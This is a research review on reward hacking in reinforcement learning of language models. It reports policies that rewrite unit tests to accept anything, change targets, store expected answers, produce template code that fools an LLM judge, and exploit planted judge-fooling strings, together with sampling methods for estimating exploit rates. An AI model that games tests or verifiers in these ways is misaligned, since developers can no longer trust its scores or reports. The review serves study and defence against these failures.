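If the policy had been learning to exploit the weak tests, false positives should have made up a growing share of the rewarded programs. That share stayed near 15% in the main runs and fell slightly for DeepSeek-Coder. Zhang then preregistered 800-step runs for the two other models, with three seeds for each test suite, and again found no growth. The evidence against growth is fairly strong for DeepSeek-Coder, because its runs would probably have detected a rise of 0.43 percentage points per 100 steps. It is weaker for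 Llama, whose runs would have missed a rise of four percentage points over the whole run about 63% of the time.

In an exploratory check, Zhang took 11 errors that kept earning reward during training and looked for them in the three untrained models. Zhang sampled new programs from these models and kept the false positives, which passed the weak tests but failed the extra ones. For 9 of the 11 errors, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among these programs as among the trained models' false positives. Other ways of counting gave 7 or 10 of the 11. Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected mistakes the models were already making.

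Training can still make wrong programs that pass the weak tests more common, even if their share of all passing programs stays constant. Suppose a policy's pass rate on those tests rises from 50% to 60%, and 15% of passing programs are wrong both before and after training. Wrong programs that pass then rise from 7.5% to 9% of all outputs, and correct programs that pass increase by the same proportion.

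The kind of error may explain why it went no further. In the largest group of false positives, the 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different, and a search for signs of cheating, such as stored test answers, found none. Ordinary bugs like these each earn reward on only one or a few problems. In Li, Pandey and Chen's multiplication experiment, training made such errors rarer, while an error that earned reward on every prompt could become more common. There was also little room for growth on the leakiest problems, because in groups with both passing and failing programs, 94.6% of the passing programs were already false positives.

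The longer runs used the same 250 problems and models of similar size, so they do not test whether the result holds on other tasks or for larger models. The result might not hold for other kinds of reward, since Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which a weak judge's errors with medical rubrics grew during training.

### A few bad examples in the training data

Editing the tests is different from writing a bug that they fail to catch. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task that allows such edits. The policy has to combine a set of numbers to reach a target, using each number exactly once. It returns one file with the problem and its answer and another with the test. It can solve the problem, or it can change either file so that the test passes anyway. The gold check compares the answer with the original problem, so it identifies every hack exactly.

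In this experiment, mentioned earlier, only two of the eight models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack with GRPO alone. After training, the 3-billion-parameter model hacked on about 60% of problems. The other six models got better at the task.

The team then fine-tuned those six models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini and ran GRPO again. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, which is common practice, but 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. No one had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find an answer.

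After fine-tuning, the six models still hacked almost never. Once GRPO began, hacking rose to 80–90% of outputs in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. It stayed below 20% in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, and near zero in Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers repeated the process with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without the cheating examples, hacking stayed near zero throughout and the model solved about 78% of problems, so the cheating examples caused the hacking in that model.

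The share of bad examples also mattered. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Hacking started latest with 5%. Llama-3.2-3B, which had mostly not hacked at 1.2%, reached a hacking rate of about 80% at all three levels. Lyu and colleagues saw a similar trend with the strings they planted to fool judges. Out of 112 combinations of run and pattern at each level, the policy exploited none at 0.3%, two at 1.2% and seven at 4.0%, a trend that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

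The form of the hack also came from the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always replaced the test with one that accepts anything, as o4-mini had done in some of its solutions. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had seen no such examples, always changed the target to a number it could reach. For the 7B model, fine-tuning supplied the exploit and reinforcement made it more frequent.

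A hack that is already common can spread with little training. In Moya and colleagues' digit-replacement experiment, hacks rose from 56.2% of accepted answers before GRPO to 97.8% afterwards, although each run sampled only 320 outputs. About 39% of the starting policy's answers contained the hack, so a frozen-model test with a gold check would have found it almost immediately.

The two models that learned to hack without bad examples are harder to classify. Khalifa and colleagues do not report a large sample from either starting model, so both may already have used the target-changing trick at a low rate before training. Changing the target after failing to reach it seems a fairly natural thing for a model to write. In their example transcript, the model tries several sums, suggests that the problem may contain an error, and then replaces the target of 57 with 175, the result of its last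 attempt.

Training on this task also changed behaviour on HumanEval, where the policies had earned no reward. Khalifa and colleagues showed the models a few of each problem's tests and used a language model to find programs written only to pass them. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, such programs rose from 3% of those that passed before any training to 38% after fine-tuning and GRPO. They stored the expected answers or returned a constant, instead of replacing the test as training had rewarded. This trick was probably not new to the model, given the starting rate of 3%, though part of that 3% could be labelling error.

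Researchers sometimes call a failure new when they have only shown that it became more common. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that imperfect rewards create new failures in models that process images and text, because in some settings the gains in training reward came mostly from outputs that a more trustworthy check rejected. The same pattern would appear if training reinforced failures that the starting model already produced.

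### Exploits that change form during training

The best candidates for new behaviour are exploits that change during training. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on programming problems and let them alter the tests that scored their programs. The prompt did not mention this option. Many outputs altered the tests from the first step, but most of these attempts failed because the model's own program could not pass the altered tests. By about step 10, the models were mostly writing ordinary solutions. From about step 25, they began altering the tests again, this time in a different way that worked, and this behaviour dominated the rest of training. The same sequence appeared in all five seeds for both models.

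After training, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of test problems when it had access to the tests. Without access, it solved 1.2%, while the same model trained without access solved 15.2%. On easier problems, where honest work earned more reward, Phi-4-mini never returned to altering the tests, but Llama-3.2-3B still did. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct programs could contribute to each update, both models returned to hacking sooner.

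A frozen-model test at step 0 would have found low exposure, because exposure counts only wrong outputs that the verifier accepts. But an auditor who also recorded failed attempts would have seen that the policy often altered the tests, and that any alteration that worked could earn a large reward.

The experiment doesn't show whether the successful version was new. Wu and Tang suggest that practice at solving problems indirectly helped the policy find a better hack, but they did not test this or search a large sample from the starting model. The policy produced 256 outputs per step, or about 6,400 in the first 25 steps. If the starting model produced the successful version 0.05% of the time, about three of those outputs would have contained it even without training. At that rate, an audit of 4,000 outputs from the starting model would have a 14% chance of missing it.

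Wu and Tang also found a direction in the models' internal activations that separates sentences about taking shortcuts from sentences about honest work. This direction barely changed during training (cosine similarity of at least 0.99), which suggests that training did not create the models' representation of shortcuts. As Zhang points out, the finding does not show whether the starting model ever wrote a successful hack.

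An appendix to the benchmark paper *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a more suggestive case, involving a verifier for agents that use apps on a simulated phone. The verifier compares an agent's actions with a reference solution and uses a language model to judge free text, such as the final answer to a question. When the team used an early version of the verifier as the reward for reinforcement learning, the agent learned to put code in its answers, and the code grew more complex as training went on. In the paper's example, the agent said it would name the contact with the most calendar events but then wrote a long, convoluted piece of template code with no answer in it, which the judge accepted. The team stopped the hacking by adding a general check on the style of the answer.

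We would expect exploits to grow more complex if each version made the next one easier to reach. As an invented example, suppose an exploit needs four unusual steps, and the starting policy takes each with probability 5%, independently of the others. The probability of the full exploit is then 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000, so a sample of 4,000 would almost certainly miss it. Now suppose that the first two steps alone sometimes fool the judge, so training raises the probability of each to 50%. The full exploit becomes 100 times as likely, at one in 1,600, before the policy has earned any reward for it. Training has only changed probabilities, but the policy is now much more likely to find an exploit that a sample from the starting model would almost certainly not have shown.

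Froger and colleagues give no rates and did not sample the starting model for code in its answers, so we cannot confirm this explanation from their account. Simple code may have been common at the start, or the complex version may have been present at a low rate all along.

### What a clean sample can miss

A frozen-model test can miss rare hacking if the auditor samples too few outputs. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a coding model that hacked 0.0% of the time before reinforcement learning, under every system prompt tested, and 49.8% of the time afterwards, under the prompt used in training. The model may still have hacked occasionally before training, so these figures don't establish that the behaviour was new. Rounding to 0.0% would hide any measured rate below 0.05%, and the true rate could be higher than the rate measured in a finite sample.

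In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, an exploit missing from the 4,000 audit samples could still have a rate of up to 0.075%. Each training run generated 300 × 256 = 76,800 outputs, so at that rate a run would be expected to meet it

76,800 × 0.00075 ≈ 58 times

even if training did nothing to make it more common. An exploit that the audit never saw can therefore give training plenty of chances to reinforce it.

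Because the run samples far more outputs than the audit, it is likely to find some rare exploits that the audit is likely to miss. An exploit that occurs in 0.004% of outputs has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in the run's 76,800 outputs, but only a 15% chance of appearing in the audit's 4,000. To be 95% confident that a run had at most a 5% chance of producing any exploit, an auditor would need about 4.6 million samples with no exploits, 60 times as many as in the run.

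A model can encounter an exploit during training without learning to use it. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, the patterns that spread had collected between 234 and 804 rewards by the time exploitation set in. Reinforcement made them more common, so the first pattern to spread in each run collected rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times its initial rate, and at up to 3.4 times in the later runs with two planted patterns. If a judge accepted all 58 appearances of the pattern and reinforcement multiplied them by 3.4, the pattern would earn only about 200 rewards by the end of the run, fewer than the minimum of 234 in the main runs. In a run of 1,200 steps, however, it could appear more than 230 times without any reinforcement.

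The same difficulty is worse for individual problems. Zhang's 16 samples per problem gave useful rankings, but three problems across the three model families had a leakiness score of zero and later had false positives in more than half of their rewarded programs. The untrained models had passed the weak tests on these problems only one, four and one times in 16 attempts. Zero errors among four passing programs is compatible with a true error rate of up to 60%.

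Outputs from training later revealed false positives on 74 problems that the audit had scored as clean. When Zhang added them, the overall rate rose only from 14.92% to 14.95%, so most of them must have been rare. The audit had estimated the overall rate well but missed many of the problems where false positives occurred. A developer who wants to repair individual test suites therefore needs a larger sample than one who only wants to know the overall rate.

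### How to tell a new exploit from a rare one

A convincing experiment would identify the exploit that training found and measure how likely it was under the starting weights. The researchers would save the starting policy, train with a gold check on frequent checkpoints, and write a detector for whatever exploit took over. They would then search for that exploit in at least as many samples from the starting policy as the training run generated.

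If the search found nothing, they could estimate the starting rate indirectly. Soubki and colleagues calculate ω by feeding the same outputs through two successive checkpoints and comparing the probabilities. Researchers could do the same with a later policy π_t and the starting policy π₀. For outputs y sampled from the later policy on ordinary prompts x,

starting rate = average of π₀(y | x) / π_t(y | x), with outputs that lack the exploit counted as zero

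This method can measure rates far below what a direct search would find. The estimate becomes unreliable if the two policies are very different, and it will usually be too low if the later policy produces only one version of the exploit. Using a checkpoint from soon after the exploit first appeared would reduce both problems.

If the estimated rate is 0.02%, a run of 76,800 outputs would produce the exploit about 15 times without any change to the policy, so training need not have created it. If the estimated rate is one in ten billion, the run would almost certainly never have produced the exploit by chance, so earlier updates must have made it more likely.

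A second set of runs could test whether those updates built the final exploit through simpler versions. Starting from the same weights, the researchers would withhold reward from the simpler versions and still reward the final one. In the Gaia2 case, they would reject answers with short pieces of code but let the judge accept the complex ones. If the final version appeared as often and as early as in the original runs, the simpler versions were unnecessary. If it disappeared, training had built it through them. Both conditions would need several seeds.

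Zhang's check of the untrained models is the closest existing work to the first part of this experiment, but it covers ordinary bugs. Khalifa and colleagues traced a hack in one model to bad examples by showing that removing them can prevent it. The starting rate is still unknown for the models that hacked without such examples, for the returning hack in Wu and Tang's runs, and for the growing code in Gaia2.

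## Can searching a fixed model's outputs stand in for training?

Training favours the outputs that score best. Best-of-N sampling imitates this without updating any weights. A developer samples N outputs for each prompt and keeps the one the verifier scores highest. A gold-standard check on the kept outputs then shows whether the higher scores reflect better work. Another substitute for reinforcement learning is to fine-tune a model on examples of an exploit and see how readily it learns the exploit.

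### How far best-of-N moves a model

Researchers usually measure how far optimisation has moved a policy with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output, take the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the new policy is to produce it than the old one, then average over the new policy's outputs. The unit is the nat. For best-of-N,

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

To see why, let u be the fraction of the model's outputs that score below a given output. For a single sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Keeping the best of N samples multiplies the probability of an output at position u by N·uᴺ⁻¹, and the average logarithm of that factor over the kept outputs is the formula above. For N = 16 it gives 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 nats. Even N = 1,000 gives only 5.9 nats.

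The formula assumes that no two outputs tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound when they do. Ties are normal with a pass/fail verifier, where best-of-N picks at random among the accepted outputs. Suppose the policy's true rates match the group in the sorting example, with 25% of programs correct, 12.5% wrong but accepted, and the rest rejected. Best-of-16 finds an accepted program 99.9% of the time, so the kept program is correct 67% of the time and wrong but accepted 33% of the time. The KL divergence is only 0.98 nats, and a larger N would hardly increase it.

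Correct and buggy accepted programs both became 2.7 times as common, so there are still two correct ones for every buggy one. Best-of-N cannot change that ratio on any prompt, whereas training can. If a pass/fail verifier accepts every correct output, best-of-N can therefore never lower the true reward, so it can show an inflated score but not reward hacking.

### Fitted curves for search and for training

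When a verifier gives graded scores, however, the highest-scoring output may be worse than an average one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this for reward models, which are language models trained on pairs of outputs to give the better one a higher score. Human ratings cost too much to collect at the necessary scale, so the gold check was a reward model with 6 billion parameters. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those pairs to serve as the verifiers. They then optimised a policy against each verifier, using either best-of-N or PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm related to GRPO.

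With d = √KL, these curves fitted the change in the gold score:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

With both methods, the gold score rises and then falls. The coefficient α sets the early gain and β the later loss, and their values differ between the methods. Larger verifiers had a smaller β, so optimising against them reduced the gold score less. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

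A small search can stop before the gold score starts to fall. With invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-N gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. At N = 16 the score is 0.99 and still rising, so a best-of-16 test would make this verifier look safe.

A developer also cannot choose N by matching the KL divergence of a planned training run. Gao and colleagues found that PPO moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-N for the same gain or loss in gold score. Training can also change features that the verifier ignores, such as the greeting that opens each answer, which adds KL divergence without adding reward. Conversely, a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence.

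The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the verifier's score instead of against distance. PPO still started with a larger gap between the two scores and later reached a higher gold score. The researchers also warned that their curves might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the verifier.

### Newer tests of the comparison

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the setup with newer models, including a gold model of 70 billion parameters, and searched up to N = 8,192. It varied M, the number of labelled comparisons used to train the verifier, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score that search could reach grew roughly with √(ln M), a term that increases by only 40% over that 500-fold range. In the paper's theory, the possible gain grows with the square root of either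 ln M or the KL divergence, whichever is smaller, so moving the policy much further than about ln M nats brings no more real improvement.

The same scaling held when an idealised form of reinforcement learning replaced best-of-N. This method gave more weight to the high-scoring outputs among the 8,192 samples, without training a policy. An output missing from the sample could not gain weight, so the result supports the curve for search but does not test actual training.

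In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) scored reward models on a benchmark of fixed outputs, then used them to improve an 8-billion-parameter policy through both search and training. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results. They also ran PPO with 17 reward models. Those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good policies, while some of the top scorers did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy. The benchmark ranking was therefore a poor guide to training results, even though it predicted search results well. These experiments measured ordinary task performance, so the findings might not carry over to reward hacking.

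Searching a fixed model's outputs and training the model can give different results, because best-of-N search uses only the order of the reward scores, while training also depends on how widely they are spread. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-N but can be worse than a less accurate one for reinforcement learning.

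### A judge that accepted more and more wrong answers

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports experiments on both training against a judge and searching against one. In the training experiments, Qwen3-4B answered grade-school mathematics questions and judged its own answers without seeing a reference answer. The model wrote four answers to each training question, and Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones. Zhou then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the accepted answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely. Zhou also limited how much reasoning the model could write, which kept its accuracy low and left many errors for the judge to accept.

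After two rounds of training, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test questions had risen from 71.6% to 93.8%. Accuracy, measured by exact comparison with the known answers, had barely changed, going from 20.9% to 20.2%. Training had therefore inflated the reward without clearly making the policy worse.

Zhou used the starting model as a fixed judge to find out whether the answers or the judge had changed. On 128 test questions, the fixed judge's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%, while the number of wrong answers stayed nearly the same. The wrong answers it accepted had become shorter on average and were neatly written, but their arithmetic was wrong. When Zhou rewarded exact matches instead, with the same algorithm and data, the judge's scores did not inflate.

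The new errors also fooled judges that had played no part in training:

| Judge | FPR before training | FPR after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |

A repeat with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge inflated the score in only three of five seeds.

Zhou largely prevented the problem by making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. This cut the judge's false-positive rate to 1.2%, whereas telling it to recompute the answer had left the rate at 71.9%. In another set of training runs, the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepted only a match. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This works only when the judge can solve the problems, as Qwen3-4B could 93% of the time when allowed to reason.

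### The bound and the risk score

Zhou also derived a limit on the gap between the judge's pass rate and the policy's accuracy. If a is the accuracy and FNR is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, then

gap = (1 − a) × FPR − a × FNR ≤ 1 − a

The gap was 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507 before training and 0.735 after, just under the limit of 0.791. More than two-thirds of the final gap therefore existed before any weight update, and a gold check on the starting policy would have found it. When the model could reason at length, its starting accuracy was 83.6%, so the limit was 0.164, and the gap after training was only 0.086.

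The inequality holds for any policy at any time. Using the starting accuracy to predict the largest possible gap after training also assumes that accuracy will not fall. But training against Egashira and colleagues' "python" verifier cut accuracy from 20.6% to 0.6%, which raised the limit on the gap from 79.4% to 99.4%.

Zhou's risk score is FPR × (1 − a), measured before training. This is simply the share of all outputs that are wrong but accepted. It correctly marks settings with high accuracy as safer, but it did not rank four sizes of Qwen3 well:

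| Model | Accuracy before training | FPR before training | Risk score | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 18.0% | 67.3% | 0.55 | 0.635 |
| 4B | 30.5% | 65.2% | 0.45 | 0.609 |
| 8B | 32.0% | 44.1% | 0.30 | 0.620 |
| 14B | 42.2% | 60.8% | 0.35 | 0.531 |

The 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest risk score but the second-largest gap. Its judge was the strictest at the start, but the judge's false-positive rate rose to 93%. The risk score uses the starting false-positive rate, so it does not account for later increases caused by changes in the policy's errors.

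### The same inflation without training

For the search experiment, Zhou switched to programming. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and judged them itself, and hidden unit tests checked whether they were correct. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the unit-test pass rate was 0.20 for a single program per problem and 0.588 for the program chosen from all 16, but the share that passed the unit tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

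Search produced numbers similar to those from training, but by a different mechanism. The judge accepted or rejected each program, and the programs stayed the same throughout, so none became more convincing. Extra samples only gave the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge independently accepts each wrong program with 20% probability, best-of-16 will find an accepted one on 1 − 0.8¹⁶ = 97% of the problems the model cannot solve.

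Search can overstate how much a verifier's random errors would harm training. If a verifier accepted a random half of wrong answers, best-of-16 would almost always find a wrong answer that it accepted, but Egashira and colleagues found that training against such a verifier did relatively little harm. Zhou's judges probably also made systematic errors, since three different judges all accepted the same wrong program 2.4 times as often as independent errors would predict. The size of the gap alone does not distinguish random errors from systematic ones.

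Search is more useful for comparing judges on the same outputs. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the gap was −0.106 under a strict prompt and 0.722 under a lenient one. Making the judge write its own solution first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for Qwen3-8B but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 for Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. A developer could learn without training a policy that this fix needs a stronger judge.

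Zhou did not search the mathematics policy's outputs with best-of-16 or train the programming policy. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether a larger gap in search predicts a larger gap after training in the same setting.

### Fine-tuning on exploits instead of rewarding them

*Investigating reward hacking* explains why EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, turned to fine-tuning. The group had built programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with a verifier that the exploit defeats and a secure verifier as the gold check. When it trained Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters with reinforcement learning, they learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks.

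The researchers then fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B each found about 35%. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS-20B still used an exploit in about 25% of cases and Qwen3-32B in fewer than 5%. The researchers suggest that the Qwen models learned so slowly from reward because they rarely use exploits unless told to look for them. They had not yet trained GPT-OSS with reinforcement learning, so they could not check whether it would also hack more than Qwen under reward.

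In 2026, EleutherAI looked for early signs of reward hacking by fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on exploits and trying to predict from the earliest checkpoints which held-out exploits would become common. Fine-tuning allowed many more experiments than reinforcement learning and gave a more predictable learning curve.

Exploits were too rare at first to count easily, so the researchers used importance sampling. They fine-tuned a second copy of the model to write exploits, took the opening words of its reasoning, and had the model under study continue from them. If the continuation was an exploit, they weighted it by how likely the model under study was to write that opening, compared with the second copy. The average of these weights estimates how often the model would hack unaided. They checked the estimates by sampling the model directly:

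| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Rate from direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |

The early estimates were up to 100,000 times too low, and the last is impossible for a probability. The openings usually discussed how to cheat, but most early exploits did not begin that way. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the successful exploits had no exploit-related word in their reasoning and looked like accidents, and by checkpoint 44 this had fallen to 16.7%. Using importance sampling from a later policy to measure an exploit's starting rate could fail for the same reason if the later policy reaches the exploit in a different way.

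The trend in the estimates was more informative than their size. Over the first few checkpoints, it perfectly separated the six cases in which an exploit later passed 10% of outputs from the ten in which it did not. But eight of those ten came from models that had never trained on exploits, so the test mostly distinguished between two kinds of training data. The method also needs checkpoints from a training run already under way.

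Fine-tuning shows the model the exploit, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy has to find the exploit and be rewarded for it. In the Wordle experiment, a small model learned the exploit by imitation but not through GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Lyu and colleagues avoided this problem by using fine-tuning only to prepare the starting policy, which they then trained with GRPO.

### An exploit found once in 100,000 outputs

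Suppose a policy produces an exploit once in 100,000 outputs and the verifier always accepts it. The chance that best-of-16 meets it on a given prompt is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁶ ≈ 0.016%

A test on 1,000 prompts would have about a 15% chance of finding the exploit even once. Finding it on half of all prompts would take about 69,000 samples per prompt. Successful searches don't change the model's weights, so the chance of finding the exploit on the next prompt stays the same.

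Training can make an exploit more common by rewarding it. If the exploit starts at one in 100,000 outputs, a run with 256 outputs per step should first produce it after about 391 steps. Suppose, for illustration, that each reward doubles the exploit's rate on every prompt. The second success should then take another 195 steps, the third another 98, and the tenth should arrive around step 780. By then the exploit would make up about 1% of outputs. Searching the same number of outputs from the fixed model, about 200,000, would find the exploit about twice and leave its rate unchanged.

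Real rewards may have a much smaller effect. If the line that Lyu and colleagues fitted to the timing of exploitation is extended far beyond its data, this exploit would take over only after more than 100,000 steps. Whether such a rare exploit takes over during training depends on how much each reward raises its rate on other prompts.

Deng and colleagues' simulator scores each problem by how much rewarding a hack on it is estimated to increase hacking on the others. The highest-scoring example was a program for colouring a grid that returned stored answers for three grid sizes and zero for every other size. Deng and colleagues also found that hacking could take over earlier when they sampled more outputs per prompt, probably because a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare hack for training to reinforce. Best-of-N is also more likely to find a rare hack in a larger sample, but it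 can't reproduce the spread of hacking from one problem to another.

### Which claims each substitute supports

Best-of-N with a gold check can show that the verifier accepts wrong outputs and that a particular policy produces them. If a developer plans to use best-of-N in the finished product, it also directly measures how that product will behave. With graded scores, a falling gold score is a good reason to expect trouble in training, because Gao and colleagues found that best-of-N and training were similar at equal verifier scores. It does not show when the trouble would start, and a clean result is only weak evidence that there are no rare exploits.

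Fine-tuning can show that a model is able to learn an exploit and apply the habit to new problems, but not that it would learn the exploit from reward alone. Deng and colleagues' simulator comes closest to forecasting training itself, but fitting it requires reinforcement learning on a smaller model. Across eight training plans, the rank correlation between predicted and actual onset was 0.85.

A direct test would use the same policy, prompts and gold check for both search and training. Researchers would run best-of-N against a dozen verifiers, record the gap for each, and then train against each one with several seeds. The set should include a verifier with purely random errors, where search is likely to exaggerate the danger, and one with a single rare exploit, which search is likely to miss.

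## Does a verifier get worse as policies get stronger, and how can that be tested?

A verifier's false-positive rate can rise during training even if the verifier stays the same, because training changes which wrong outputs the policy produces. This rise, known as verifier degradation, has two possible causes. A more capable policy may make subtler mistakes, which are harder for any verifier to catch. Training against a verifier also rewards the mistakes that verifier misses, so the policy may make more of them even if it becomes no more capable.

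Suppose a judge accepts 5% of blunders and 50% of subtle errors. If 90% of a weak policy's wrong answers are blunders and the rest are subtle errors, the judge's false-positive rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%. For a stronger policy whose wrong answers are split evenly between the two, the rate is 27.5%, even though neither policy was trained against the judge. Now suppose the judge also accepts any answer that contains self-praise. If training makes the weak policy add self-praise to 40% of its wrong answers without making it better at the task, the rate rises to 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 9.5% = 45.7%.

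Testing a verifier on frozen models of increasing strength can show whether subtler errors get past it. Testing whether training pushes a policy towards outputs the verifier wrongly accepts requires checkpoints from a run that used the verifier as its reward. The remedies also differ, since a developer can often patch a judge that rewards self-praise, but catching subtle errors may take a more capable judge.

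### Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of ability without training any models. Fifteen models solved problems and then judged one another's solutions. The judging model, or verifier, saw the problem and a solution but no reference answer, and reasoned before giving a verdict. The 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions all had known answers, so the researchers could calculate how often each verifier rejected a wrong solution.

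Weak models fail on many easy problems that strong models solve, which could distort the comparison. The researchers therefore compared rejection rates only on problems that every model got wrong at least once in 64 attempts.

On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The same trend appeared in all three subjects and for nearly every verifier. Verifiers accepted correct solutions only slightly more often as solvers got stronger.

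This may be because errors in wrong solutions are harder to spot when the solver is stronger. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other obvious errors, and a separate language model found fewer such errors in the wrong solutions of stronger models. In the case studies, strong models made one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it.

With strong solvers, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B both missed more errors as verifiers, and GPT-4o's advantage shrank. Discarding the solutions that either one rejected raised a strong solver's accuracy by at most 10 percentage points.

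The fall from 68% to 17% comes from a single pairing, and its verifier and stronger solver are both Qwen models, so they may share misconceptions. Mistakes in the answer keys could also exaggerate the fall, because correct solutions marked wrong make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors. Verification is also easier with a reference answer, which these verifiers did not have.

### Training against a weak judge and a strong one

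Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked a judge's errors while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to answer medical and science questions. The judge, either GPT-4o-mini (weak) or GPT-OSS-120B (strong), decided which rubric criteria each answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. On medical answers from the starting policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a reference panel on 82.9% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%. The panel, made up of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, was never used to compute the reward.

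The researchers compared checkpoints 25 training iterations apart. At each one, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

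These figures are shares of new credits, so they can rise even if the judge's false-positive rate does not. Suppose the policy newly meets 60 criteria between two checkpoints and the judge wrongly credits 40 others, so 40% of the new credits are wrong. If the policy later learns more slowly and newly meets only 20, the same number of mistakes makes up 67% of the new credits. Some wrong credits may disappear by the next checkpoint, so they need not accumulate.

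The rewards are better evidence that the weak judge got worse, because its scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. If the policy meets about as many criteria as before but the judge credits more of them, the judge is probably crediting more criteria that the policy has not met. The policy trained on the weak judge also lost quality on HealthBench, an external benchmark of medical conversations. Its score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, a loss of a quarter of its earlier gain. The policy trained on the strong judge scored 0.316 at the end, close to its best.

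Two other results suggest that training against the weak judge mattered more than the policy's ability. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies earned higher panel scores, but at every size the share of new credits that were wrong started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Across 53,447 wrong credits, the judges accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred claims that the answer had not made, or accepted loosely related content. The proportions of these mistakes barely changed during training, which fits a policy that triggers the same errors by the judges more often.

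This evidence is indirect, and each setting had only one run. The most useful missing measurement is how GPT-4o-mini scores the checkpoints trained against GPT-OSS-120B. If it made as many mistakes on those, greater ability or training on rubrics in general would explain the rise. If it made fewer, training against GPT-4o-mini would be the likelier cause.

Even the strong judge did not guarantee better answers. After medical training with it, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the starting model's answer on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and very little penalised errors or padding. The judge mostly applied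 the rubric as written, but the rubric was incomplete, so measuring the judge's errors against it would not have revealed the problem.

### How a falling error share can hide a worse verifier

Researchers often report the share of rewarded outputs that are wrong. As the policy becomes more accurate, that share can fall even if the verifier gets worse. In this invented example, the verifier accepts every correct output.

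| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 30% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 15% |
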